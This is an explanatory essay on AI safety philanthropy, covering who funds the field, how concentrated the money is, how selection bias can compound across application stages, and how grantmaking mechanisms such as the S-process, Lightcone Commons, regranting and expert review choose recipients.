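# Concentration and selection bias in AI safety funding

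## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a biased choice would mean

AI safety is the field that aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, especially the large and irreversible harm that very capable systems might do. Some researchers study how to make a system follow its users' intentions (the alignment problem), and others study how to test a system's abilities or inspect its inner workings. Specialists in law and policy work on standards and treaties. Many people in the field work at the companies that build the most capable models. The rest work in nonprofits, universities and small firms and depend on outside money. Most of that money comes from a few wealthy donors, advised by professional grantmakers who decide or recommend which projects to fund. People in the field dispute whether these grantmakers choose well or favor certain people and ideas for reasons that have little to do with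 the quality of the work.

Funding totals depend on how the field is defined. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, covers only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. It used published grants to estimate that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave $63.6m to AI safety in 2024. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, puts its 2024 total at $168m, but that figure also includes security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and recruitment).

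### What the money buys

Most of the money is spent on people's time. The same survey found from the tax returns of two research nonprofits that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. The rest goes on offices, travel and, increasingly, computing power, since experiments on AI models need a lot of it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes grantmakers urging the organisations they already support to budget for more computing and for salaries high enough to attract top talent. Redwood Research is to get more than $70m over two years on those terms. Coefficient also funds organisations that do not yet exist. It approved $160m, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving, and an initial $10m for an institute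 that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

Training programmes also receive safety funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received $25.6m over three years from Coefficient, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and now makes small grants, some as low as $100. Small grants can matter a good deal. EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all.

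Most of this money is given as grants, which leave the funder owning nothing. An equity investment buys a share of a company, which may later be worth far more than it cost, or nothing. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind most of Coefficient's money, have done both. Forbes India reported that their foundation gave $30m to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and holds no stake in OpenAI, and that Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500m by mid-November 2025. The couple had by then moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Coefficient itself now invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes how the malaria charity receives the shares. Halcyon Futures, an incubator for new safety organisations, offers nonprofits grants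 of up to $3m and companies investments of up to $5m, sometimes much more.

The count excludes the safety teams that AI companies employ, because managers assign staff to that work and no grantmaker chooses among applicants. Spending on these teams is also hard to compare with grants. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) pointed out that when a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the recorded cost of that person's work rose roughly tenfold, whether or not their output changed. The *Overview* survey estimated that the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture cost $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m, by multiplying headcount by average wages and doubling the result. That estimate is several years old, and its author thought it low even then because it made little allowance for computing.

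### The funders and their fortunes

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, whose wealth comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, and from his later software company, Asana. According to Observer, Good Ventures holds the fortune, and Coefficient researches and recommends the grants. Other donors have begun to contribute. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they gave over $200m that year across all the organisation's causes, not only AI.

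The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder for its main 2026 round. Longview Philanthropy, which has no founding fortune, advises rich people on their giving and runs private funds for those who give more than $100,000. It sends the reports of those funds to the donors instead of publishing them. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, with money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy.

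Two funders have served smaller donors and smaller projects. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from individuals and institutions from 2017 until August 2026, and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m in total. EA Funds then closed it and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Manifund is a website where anyone can post a proposal or fund one. It also gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who award grants on their own judgement.

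Governments fund AI safety work from taxes. The British government announced £100m for a taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023, and the US National Science Foundation set aside $20m for safety research over 2023 and 2024. Company-linked funders get their money from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023, has had over $10m to give, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give more than both. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported after the company's stock market listing in November 2026.

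Several funders on this list share a source of money. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient and part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Through Open Philanthropy, it also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and $5m of the National Science Foundation's $20m. An accurate count of independent funders therefore requires tracing the money back to its original donors.

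The field was tiny until recently. In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did nearly all of its work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put their combined spending at $1.75m. By 2016 more than 50 organisations were spending about $6.6m, and much of that spread came from grants by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tuna and Moskovitz had supported with $1m. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32m in half a year before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1bn for the year. The early figures cover spending across the whole field, with rough guesses for company teams, while the later ones cover a single funder's commitments, but the growth would look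 large after any adjustment. It has brought in few new funders so far. According to the July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field a long time.

### Concentration and selection bias

Concentration is the degree to which few funders supply, or few recipients receive, most of the money. A standard way to express it is the effective number of funders. If funder $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the total, then

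$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Ten funders who give equal amounts have an effective number of ten. If one of four funders gives 70% and the others give 10% each, the effective number is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. The same formula works for recipients.

The formula does not account for whether the funders' fortunes rise and fall together, and in AI safety they may. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so that a crash in the industry would cut several budgets at once. He gives no figures. A long list of supporters can also make an organisation look more independent than it is. The research nonprofit FAR.AI named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but having five supporters gives an organisation little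 independence if one of them pays for most of its work.

Selection bias in grantmaking is a systematic difference in who gets money that the merit of the work does not explain. A grantmaker who misjudges proposals at random wastes money, but this isn't selection bias because the errors don't consistently favour anyone.

Concentration and selection bias can occur separately. A sole funder who chose grantees by lottery would be unbiased despite controlling all the money, while a hundred small donors who all met their grantees through the same social circle might be badly biased. But concentration leaves applicants with fewer chances at a second opinion. If one funder pays for most of a field, an applicant whom that funder underrates has few other places to apply.

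An uneven allocation, on its own, is poor evidence of bias. In 2014, two organisations received nearly all the money because almost nobody else was doing the work. In China, which has 539 billionaires, independent AI safety groups have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. The article attributes much of this to charity rules that make independent organisations hard to fund even where the money exists. A world map of grants would show the gap, but not whether prejudice among American grantmakers contributed to it.

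Showing bias requires a standard of merit, and the field has not agreed on one. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If that is right, the results of a few dozen grants over a few years cannot show whether a funder had good judgment or good luck. Later fundraising is not a reliable test either, because it shows what the next funder liked. If the two funders share a taste, the projects they favour can pass the test whatever their merit. For example, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents as a success the $143,000 that four people gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160m. It may well have been an excellent grant, but the later funding does not establish that.

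Studying selection bias also requires a record of the people who got no funding. Manifund (2026) compiles Trace, a database of AI safety donations, from funders' grant lists and tax filings, with guesses for funders that do not report. Trace is useful for studying concentration, but it cannot settle a question about bias because it lists only donations that were made. Counts of rejections are rare and lack detail. Manifund gives one for grantmaking.ai, a scheme that distributed $1m in 2026. Of 581 applications, reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects (5.7%) received money. A small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. These figures give a success rate, but they do not show whether successful and unsuccessful applicants differed in anything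 except quality.

For the largest sums, there may be no refusals to record, because grantmakers can't turn down projects they haven't heard of. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

### Where people drop out

A person with a good project has to hear that money exists, apply, have the application read carefully, win a first grant, and later win a renewal. Some people are lost at each stage, for different reasons.

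Donors also have to hear about projects. According to EA Funds, donors who give alone tend to see organisations with communications staff and established networks, and to miss work that has not yet gained attention. Applying is also harder for people without savings, because most would-be founders face months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job. Some applicants who cannot wait for an answer start a PhD or take secure work instead, and in a funder's files they would look like people who lost interest.

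Whether a proposal gets a careful reading depends on how much time the grantmaker has. Coefficient said in September 2026 that staff time was the main limit on its work, and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that gives up to $100m a year, does not reply to most proposals. Grantmakers who are short of time have an obvious reason to start with the names they know. Most people would look for bias first in the decision to fund or reject a proposal. Renewals get less attention, though they can involve much larger sums and are open only to groups that received a first grant. When Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, it committed $68m over three years, more than double what it had given over the previous four.

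Small differences in pass rates compound across these stages. Suppose 50% of one group passes each stage, but only 40% of a second group does, even though its members' projects are just as good. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people from each group.

| Stage passed | First group | Second group | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Heard of the money | 500 | 400 | 80% |
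| Applied | 250 | 160 | 64% |
| Got a careful reading | 125 | 64 | 51% |
| Won a first grant | 63 | 26 | 41% |
| Won a renewal | 31 | 10 | 33% |

After four stages the second group's rate is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ of the first group's, although no single stage looks alarming. The gap at any one stage would also be hard to detect, because with 100 people from each group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 50 against 40 about one time in six. A funder that audited only its final decisions would compare the 125 and 64 people who reached the last stage, find success rates of 50% and 40%, and miss the roughly 1,800 people lost at earlier stages.

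The 80% figure is hypothetical, and the result depends on every gap favouring the same group. If a training programme made the second group 25% more likely than the first to apply, that would cancel one of the other gaps. But people who get through a harder early filter are probably stronger on average than those who faced an easier one, so they should do better at the next stage. Equal success rates among applicants would then be a sign of bias.

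People hold three competing views of how AI safety funders choose what to support. One is that a few expert funders who rely on their own judgement serve the field well, because they can back unusual work quickly without waiting for a committee to agree. Another is that too few people decide, and that they know one another and their applicants too well to judge fairly or notice what they miss. The third is that the problem is the source of the money, since funders whose wealth depends on AI companies may steer support away from work that threatens those companies.

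## How funders decide which projects and people to support

Funders differ in whose judgement they rely on. Coefficient Giving uses its own staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invites about a dozen evaluators to score applications, and a program converts their scores into funding amounts. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a small group of managers voted. Manifund leaves much of the choice to its regrantors. Public bodies and science foundations send written proposals to specialists. Investors buy shares in companies.

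The table gives a sense of scale. The staff numbers are from mid-2026, and some are estimates. Coefficient's grant count includes only grants it lists publicly.

| Funder | Who chooses | Grants in 2025 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff | 226 | 70 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Invited evaluators, weighted by the funder | 89 | 8 |
| Manifund | Regrantors and users of the website | 234 | 1 |
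| Schmidt Sciences | Staff, through calls for academic proposals | 27 | 2 |

### Staff who look for grantees

Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, so its first selection happens before it compares any proposals and depends on whom its grantmakers already know, read or hear about. If about 70 people handle the $1bn or more that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, each handles about $14m on average.

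Calls for proposals give a chance to people whom no grantmaker has met. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which Coefficient Giving issued under its old name, applicants choose a research area from a list, check its eligibility criteria and send an expression of interest. For an earlier call on AI governance, the funder took short expressions of interest in six subject areas. An outsider can fill in a short form with little effort. But staff choose the areas before anyone applies, so a researcher whose work fits none of them is at a disadvantage, however fairly staff read the forms.

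In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations or launch large new programmes at existing ones. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding. "Pre-seed" funding, $200,000 to $2m, is for developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months. "Seed" funding, $2m to $20m, is for launching an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Above that, Coefficient will consider $20m to $200m or more. A founder whose first few months go well can apply for the next size immediately.

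A candidate first sends Coefficient a short submission. Software discards submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal describing their track record, abilities and plans, and then hold a short pitch meeting. Especially strong candidates go straight to the meeting. Coefficient aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. It does not expect to answer every submission, and it may close the call if too many arrive.

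Grantmakers rely heavily on personal judgement in this process because they have little else to go on. Coefficient tells founders that success, meaning a catastrophe avoided, is nearly impossible to measure, and that experts in the field disagree on basic assumptions. It says it wants ambitious people who move quickly and can build excellent teams, qualities that a grantmaker has to judge from a career history and a conversation.

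Personal connections can influence selection even before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a programme of talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, direct approaches by staff, and pitch days with partner organisations. Scouts may well find engineers who have never heard of Coefficient, but those who ask around among friends will mostly find people already known in the field. Coefficient also sensibly advises would-be founders to talk first to people who may already be working on the problem, partly because they will gain useful connections and credible supporters. Founders who follow this advice will have references from inside the field when they apply.

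Grantmakers also get to know researchers through training programmes. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Max Nadeau, a program officer on Coefficient's technical safety team, mentors fellows at MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The background he looks for includes earlier mentorship programmes and jobs at technical safety organisations. A grantmaker can learn far more about someone by working with them than by reading an application form, but only about people who got into the programme.

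### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method called the S-process. The name is short for "simulation process", because evaluators and funders can see how different scores would change where the money goes. A round takes six to eight months. The first round, in late 2019, distributed $2m, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 round recommended $34.3m.

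The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application form is also a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that a single person can approve from their own budget. The fund calls these people speculators, and Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks them. Only a Speculation Grant guarantees that the fund's evaluators will consider an application. The rules allow evaluators to consider applications without one, but over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

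An applicant needs only one speculator's approval to enter a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, reports about 40 speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20m. Eighteen of them had agreed to publish their names. Five of the nine publicly named evaluators in the 2025 round are among those 18, so some people help decide both who enters a round and who receives money in it.

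A speculator's budget rises or falls with the evaluators' later opinion of the grants. In the fund's example, a speculator starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. In the next round, the evaluators judge that the grant was worth as much as $33,000 spent at the value of that round's best dollar. If Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times such values, the speculator receives $99,000 and now has $249,000. Speculators' own scores don't count toward their new budgets, so a speculator who wants more influence has reason to predict what the next evaluators will like. The budget of a speculator with unusual taste will shrink unless the evaluators come to share that taste.

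The fund and Tallinn also choose the evaluators. In 2021 Tallinn picked them for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, with some randomness in the final selection. The evaluators look through the applications, declare their conflicts of interest and vote on them at the first meeting. An evaluator with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but must otherwise stay out of the discussion. They cannot fund that applicant, though the other evaluators can.

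For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much each additional dollar would be worth. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be of no use, and the shape of the curve in between. Evaluators also draw a curve for keeping the money until a later round. They then discuss their disagreements over several meetings and can revise their numbers until the last one ends. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values sending money through each of them. The program then has the evaluators take turns giving a small amount, $1,000 in 2021, to whichever project they value most given what each has already received. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

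### A worked round

Suppose two evaluators direct $300,000 each, and three projects, X, Y and Z, have applied. The value of each additional dollar to a project falls linearly, reaching zero once the project has received $300,000. The first evaluator values the first dollar at 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z. The second values it at 0 for X, 6 for Y and 9 for Z.

At the start the first evaluator gives only to X and the second only to Z. As those two projects fill up, a dollar to Y becomes the better buy, and each evaluator begins to divide the money between Y and a personal favourite. By the time the money runs out, a further dollar is worth the same to each evaluator in either of the projects they support. With amounts in thousands of dollars,

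$$10\left(1-\frac{x}{300}\right)=6\left(1-\frac{y}{300}\right)=9\left(1-\frac{z}{300}\right),\qquad x+y+z=600$$

The common value comes out at about 2.65. If the evaluators average their scores instead and spend the $600,000 as one person, the first-dollar values become 5 for X, 6 for Y and 4.5 for Z, and the same calculation stops at about 1.70. The two rules produce these grants, to the nearest thousand dollars:

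| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator's value for the first dollar | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second evaluator's value for the first dollar | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Grant if they take turns | $221,000 | $168,000 | $212,000 |
| Grant if they average | $198,000 | $215,000 | $187,000 |

When two evaluators take turns choosing projects, the method favours projects that one of them rates highly, even if the other does not. Averaging their scores favours projects that neither rates very low. Project Y is neither evaluator's favourite, so it comes last when they take turns, but it comes first when they average their scores because neither thinks it worthless.

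Consistent with the first rule, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) wrote in its announcement for the second half of 2023 that its system favours "things that at least one Recommender [evaluator] is excited to fund" and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2024 the fund partly adopted the second rule by adding a simulated evaluator whose scores are the average of everyone's (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). This averaged evaluator directed $3.58m of the $34.33m in 2025, or about a tenth (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

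The effects of both rules are visible in the 2025 grants. FAR.AI received $919,000, of which $676,000 came through the averaged evaluator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,607,000, all but $46,000 of it from the three evaluators of the round's "Freedom Track", which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority. None of the institute's money came through the averaged evaluator, but its average score was not necessarily low. The Freedom Track money may already have raised its total past the point where the averaged scores favoured giving it more.

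The weight Tallinn gives each evaluator can matter as much as the scores. In 2025, six evaluators in the Main Track directed $14.97m. The three in the Freedom Track directed $13.99m, far more than the $2m to $4m the fund had estimated. The three in the Fairness Track, which is for work that empowers the disempowered, directed $1.8m. Evaluators could support work outside their track's subject. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11m in total, so most of the Freedom Track evaluators' money went to other work.

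An evaluator can only decline to fund a project, so the program treats an evaluator who is indifferent to a project the same as one who thinks it is dangerous. In the worked round, the result would not change if the second evaluator believed that X was dangerous. In 2021 any evaluator could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the grant. The evaluators unanimously gave up the power to hide grants during the round, because anyone who had it and stayed silent would seem to endorse every grant on the list. By 2023 an evaluator could instead disown a grant publicly, but nobody did so in the second round of that year.

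### What one evaluator saw

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, wrote the most detailed insider account of the S-process. He was one of six evaluators in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6m. He praised the other evaluators for their seriousness and honesty but worried about what the process encouraged.

Much of Mowshowitz's concern was about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He is not a member, and the fund has no formal tie to the movement. But he reported that most of the money went to organisations whose applications carried effective altruist branding, and that reputations and relationships within the movement strongly influenced the decisions.

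In 2021 the evaluators had more money than they could give to projects they trusted. Mowshowitz thought that any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Convincing one evaluator that a project was better than doing nothing was therefore mostly enough, even if other applicants had better projects. The evaluators screened applicants by asking whether they could trust the person, whether anyone knew them, whether the project might do harm, and whether anything about it made people uncomfortable.

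From this he drew up a list of what would win an applicant more money, stressing that he did not approve of everything on it. An organisation should actually apply, ask for a lot of money and have a credible plan for spending it. It should describe its impact in a way that fits a familiar cause, look competent, avoid obvious risks of harm and never be caught lying. It should also associate with insiders, but not so closely that it creates a conflict of interest.

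Mowshowitz gave three reasons why knowing insiders helped applicants. Those who did heard about the fund and learned what it looked for. Evaluators didn't have time to investigate every organisation properly, so they relied on what they or people they trusted already thought of the applicant. Familiar people also got the benefit of the doubt, because everyone expected them to know the unwritten rules. But applicants were in the best position if the evaluators knew them well and none was a close friend, because too close a tie could reduce their funding. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the application of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and believed that it lost a decent amount of money as a result.

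The advice to ask for a lot follows from the mathematics. Suppose that in the worked round X persuades the first evaluator that it could use up to $600,000, with the first dollar still worth 10. The evaluator now puts all $300,000 into X, because even the last dollar is worth 5, while a dollar to Y is by then worth only 3.6. X's grant rises from $221,000 to $300,000, Y's falls to $120,000 and Z's to $180,000, although X is no better at its work than before. Averaging would not prevent this, since X would get about $296,000 under that rule.

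His account is one person's impression of one round, and he was already a critic of effective altruism when he joined. He did not compare the applicants who got money with those who didn't, so he could not estimate how much more money insiders got because of their advantage. But he had helped make the decisions he described, including some six- and seven-figure grants that he thought had received remarkably little investigation. He proposed letting evaluators give harmful projects negative scores, first funding whatever most evaluators would independently support, and hiring staff to investigate every applicant before the evaluators began.

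By 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the earlier shortage of good projects had given way to an abundance. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he wrote that many good applicants in the 2025 round were outgrowing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's ability to support them. He still lacked the time to seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on heuristics despite working well beyond the required hours.

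In the same post he told donors to give where they have local knowledge. He reasoned that big funders have probably already paid for the obvious good projects, so the obvious ones that remain are those that others looked at and did not fully fund. An obscure project that a donor knows well, he thought, is more likely to be a real find. This argument conflicts somewhat with his complaint about insiders, since a grantmaker who backs an acquaintance is also using local knowledge. It does support having many donors who know different people.

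In the 2026 round, evaluators had better software, including AI tools, and more money, though Mowshowitz would happily have given away far more than was available. More than 200 applications remained even after the speculators' filter. The fund expects an evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, an average of less than nine minutes per application before subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz again spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and said the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications. He complained in particular about procedures that made evaluators look at every application several times to little purpose.

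### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and was an evaluator alongside Mowshowitz in 2021, launched a new version of the S-process in 2026 called Lightcone Commons. Any funder with a substantial sum to give can join after talking with Habryka about confidentiality, and can leave before committing money. He planned a round every three months and expected the first, which closed to applicants in August 2026, to distribute $15m to $25m. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among its funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund and a similar fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, planned to put in about $2m each.

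Evaluators on the platform rank projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder in the round. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way, and can also rank projects directly. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both support. The funder who supports a larger amount pays the rest. For example, if a funder with $2m would support a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $1m would support it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder adds the other $50,000. The project gets $150,000, of which the smaller funder pays about $83,000. As in the S-process, the total is the highest amount that any one funder supports.

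Sharing costs by formula deals with a problem in the older rounds, where several evaluators often liked the same project and whoever paid for it first had less left for their other choices. A participant can still save money by hiding their enthusiasm and letting others pay, but this would be hard to do unnoticed because everyone on the platform can see the rankings by default. Mowshowitz, who is one of the platform's evaluators, thinks the rules are good enough for people to participate honestly.

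Lightcone Commons drops the requirement for a Speculation Grant. It has no special tracks, and evaluators need not attend meetings, cover every application or speak to one another. They can keep to subjects they understand, which is Habryka's way of addressing the overload of 2026. A screening team reads each application on arrival, but one outside every evaluator's subject may not be read again. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied. Habryka imported recent applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, so an applicant to one of those could reach several other funders without filling in another form.

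No one can block someone else's grant. A funder can give individuals a budget for immediate grants between rounds. If the same project receives money in the next round, the first part of that money refills the individual's budget, much as the S-process repays its speculators.

Each evaluator earns 2% of the money that funders send through them, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower rates for very large sums. At the full rate, an evaluator who directs $5m earns $100,000. The fee pays for the time that Mowshowitz and others lacked. It also gives evaluators a reason to please funders, because their pay depends on how many funders trust them.

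Acquaintance matters most on this platform when funders decide which evaluators to trust. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those funders bring themselves. He tells funders that they need only two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about ten if they have to get to know the ones on offer, and about 50 if they choose projects themselves. A busy donor with a knowledgeable friend will probably bring that friend as the evaluator.

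### Votes and individual budgets

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made grants of $5,000 to $200,000, decided by vote. In the fund's early years, any manager could veto any grant. A veto favours projects without detractors even more strongly than averaging does. In the worked example, the second evaluator could have vetoed X, leaving its champion no way to fund it.

Managers recorded their possible conflicts of interest next to the application, and the other managers decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, the others had always agreed with the manager's own view. A later written policy said that relatively few conflicts should stop a grant or exclude a manager entirely, and that in return managers would be very open about their ties. Managers did have to step aside if they were in a romantic or sexual relationship with an applicant, or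 had been within the past year. The S-process is stricter, because an evaluator with a recognised conflict cannot fund the applicant at all. The looser rule lets the person who knows the applicant best take part in the decision, which helps if that person judges fairly but does harm otherwise.

Manifund's regrantors can choose grants without a vote. Manifund (2025) announced ten regrantors for its 2025 programme, each with a budget of at least $100,000, and encouraged early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A regrantor can offer to fund someone who hasn't applied, and the money can arrive within days. The proposals and grants are public, so anyone can see whom a regrantor chose.

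The important selection here is Manifund's choice of regrantors, whom it picks for their expertise in the field. The ten included employees of Google DeepMind, the research nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and another funder, Longview Philanthropy. People in such jobs hear about promising work early, often from colleagues and friends. A researcher none of the ten has met can still post a proposal on the website, but has to get someone's attention there.

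### Expert review

Public bodies and science foundations usually publish a call for written proposals. Specialists assess the proposals against stated criteria, and staff or a panel then choose among those that did well. At the US National Science Foundation, for example, outside reviewers comment on a proposal and a program officer recommends whether to fund it. Unknown applicants can be sure that someone will read their proposals, which neither Coefficient nor Manifund promises. Funders exercise judgement when they word the call and choose reviewers, and in a field as small as AI safety, many reviewers will know the applicants' names and work.

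The largest public programme of this kind for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By the time it announced its first 60 awards, its funding had reached £27m. If those awards used all of it, they would average £450,000, several times the largest grants that the Long-Term Future Fund normally made. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* covers applications from abroad and a due diligence check that applicants can fail. The programme spends both public and private money, as its partners include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Anthropic and OpenAI.

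Schmidt Sciences also runs its own calls for proposals. Its 27 grants in 2025 totalled about $10m, an average of some $370,000 each. Applicants to such programmes need a written research plan that will convince other specialists, and many will have a university to help them write it. Someone with a half-formed idea and no institution has a better chance with a regrantor.

### Investors in AI safety companies

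Some funders decide whether to offer a company a grant or an investment only after reviewing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes this choice case by case. Its evaluators score companies in the same round as charities, and its 2025 list includes several companies, such as Seldon Labs and Ulyssean. A company must already exist and have a bank account, and the fund may attach stricter conditions if it is outside the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Lightcone Commons also handles investments through its ordinary rounds, so the same evaluators assess companies and nonprofits.

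Coefficient has narrower rules for Tailwind, and will consider only public-benefit corporations (companies legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit) whose work has a clear charitable aim. With the founder's consent, staff can refer the best of the other companies to investors they know who care about safety. Staff act as the first filter for these founders, and their introduction may matter more than the submission itself.

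An investor, unlike a grantmaker, has to weigh the good a company might do separately from the money it might make. Coefficient warns founders that revenue will not necessarily track the impact they care about. A firm that sells testing tools to AI companies may grow quickly because customers like the tools, even if the tests catch nothing dangerous, while a firm with a better test that nobody wants to buy will struggle to raise money. An investor who gives up some return for safety has to decide how much, and cannot work that out from the company's accounts.

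## The case for a few expert funders who rely on judgement

The fullest case for leaving the choice to a few expert funders comes from Holden Karnofsky, who approved the grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with Cari Tuna in 2016. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organisation was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. He was writing about all its causes, including AI risk.

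### A few large successes

The argument starts from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1m. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he saw them as equally promising. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant, with a few enormous successes ("hits") making up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that this list may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the grants that worked.

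Committees are bad at picking gambles of this kind. Suppose an unusual but excellent project appeals to 30% of experts, and a sound, conventional one appeals to 80%. One expert alone would back the unusual project 30% of the time. Five experts judging independently and deciding by majority vote would back it only 16% of the time, but would back the conventional project 94% of the time. If all five had to agree, they would approve the unusual project about once in 400 tries.

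Karnofsky therefore wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, and hoped eventually to leave each cause largely to the staff member who knew it best. He also refused to require strong evidence, agreement among experts or a full written justification, because each of these would screen out ideas that other funders had overlooked. Later that year, Karnofsky (2016) confirmed in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that the organisation had deliberately given individual leaders and program officers this much weight in its process.

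This is a good argument for having few people behind each decision, but not for having few funders in the field. A hundred funders with one decision-maker each would fit it at least as well. Karnofsky himself preferred "a world of individuals pursuing ideas that they're excited about" to one in which people first reach a consensus.

### Who is able to judge

One reason to rely on a few expert funders is that few people know enough to choose projects well. Coefficient's 2026 hiring notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient has an obvious reason to stress the shortage when hiring, but the workloads there and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggest that the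 shortage is real.

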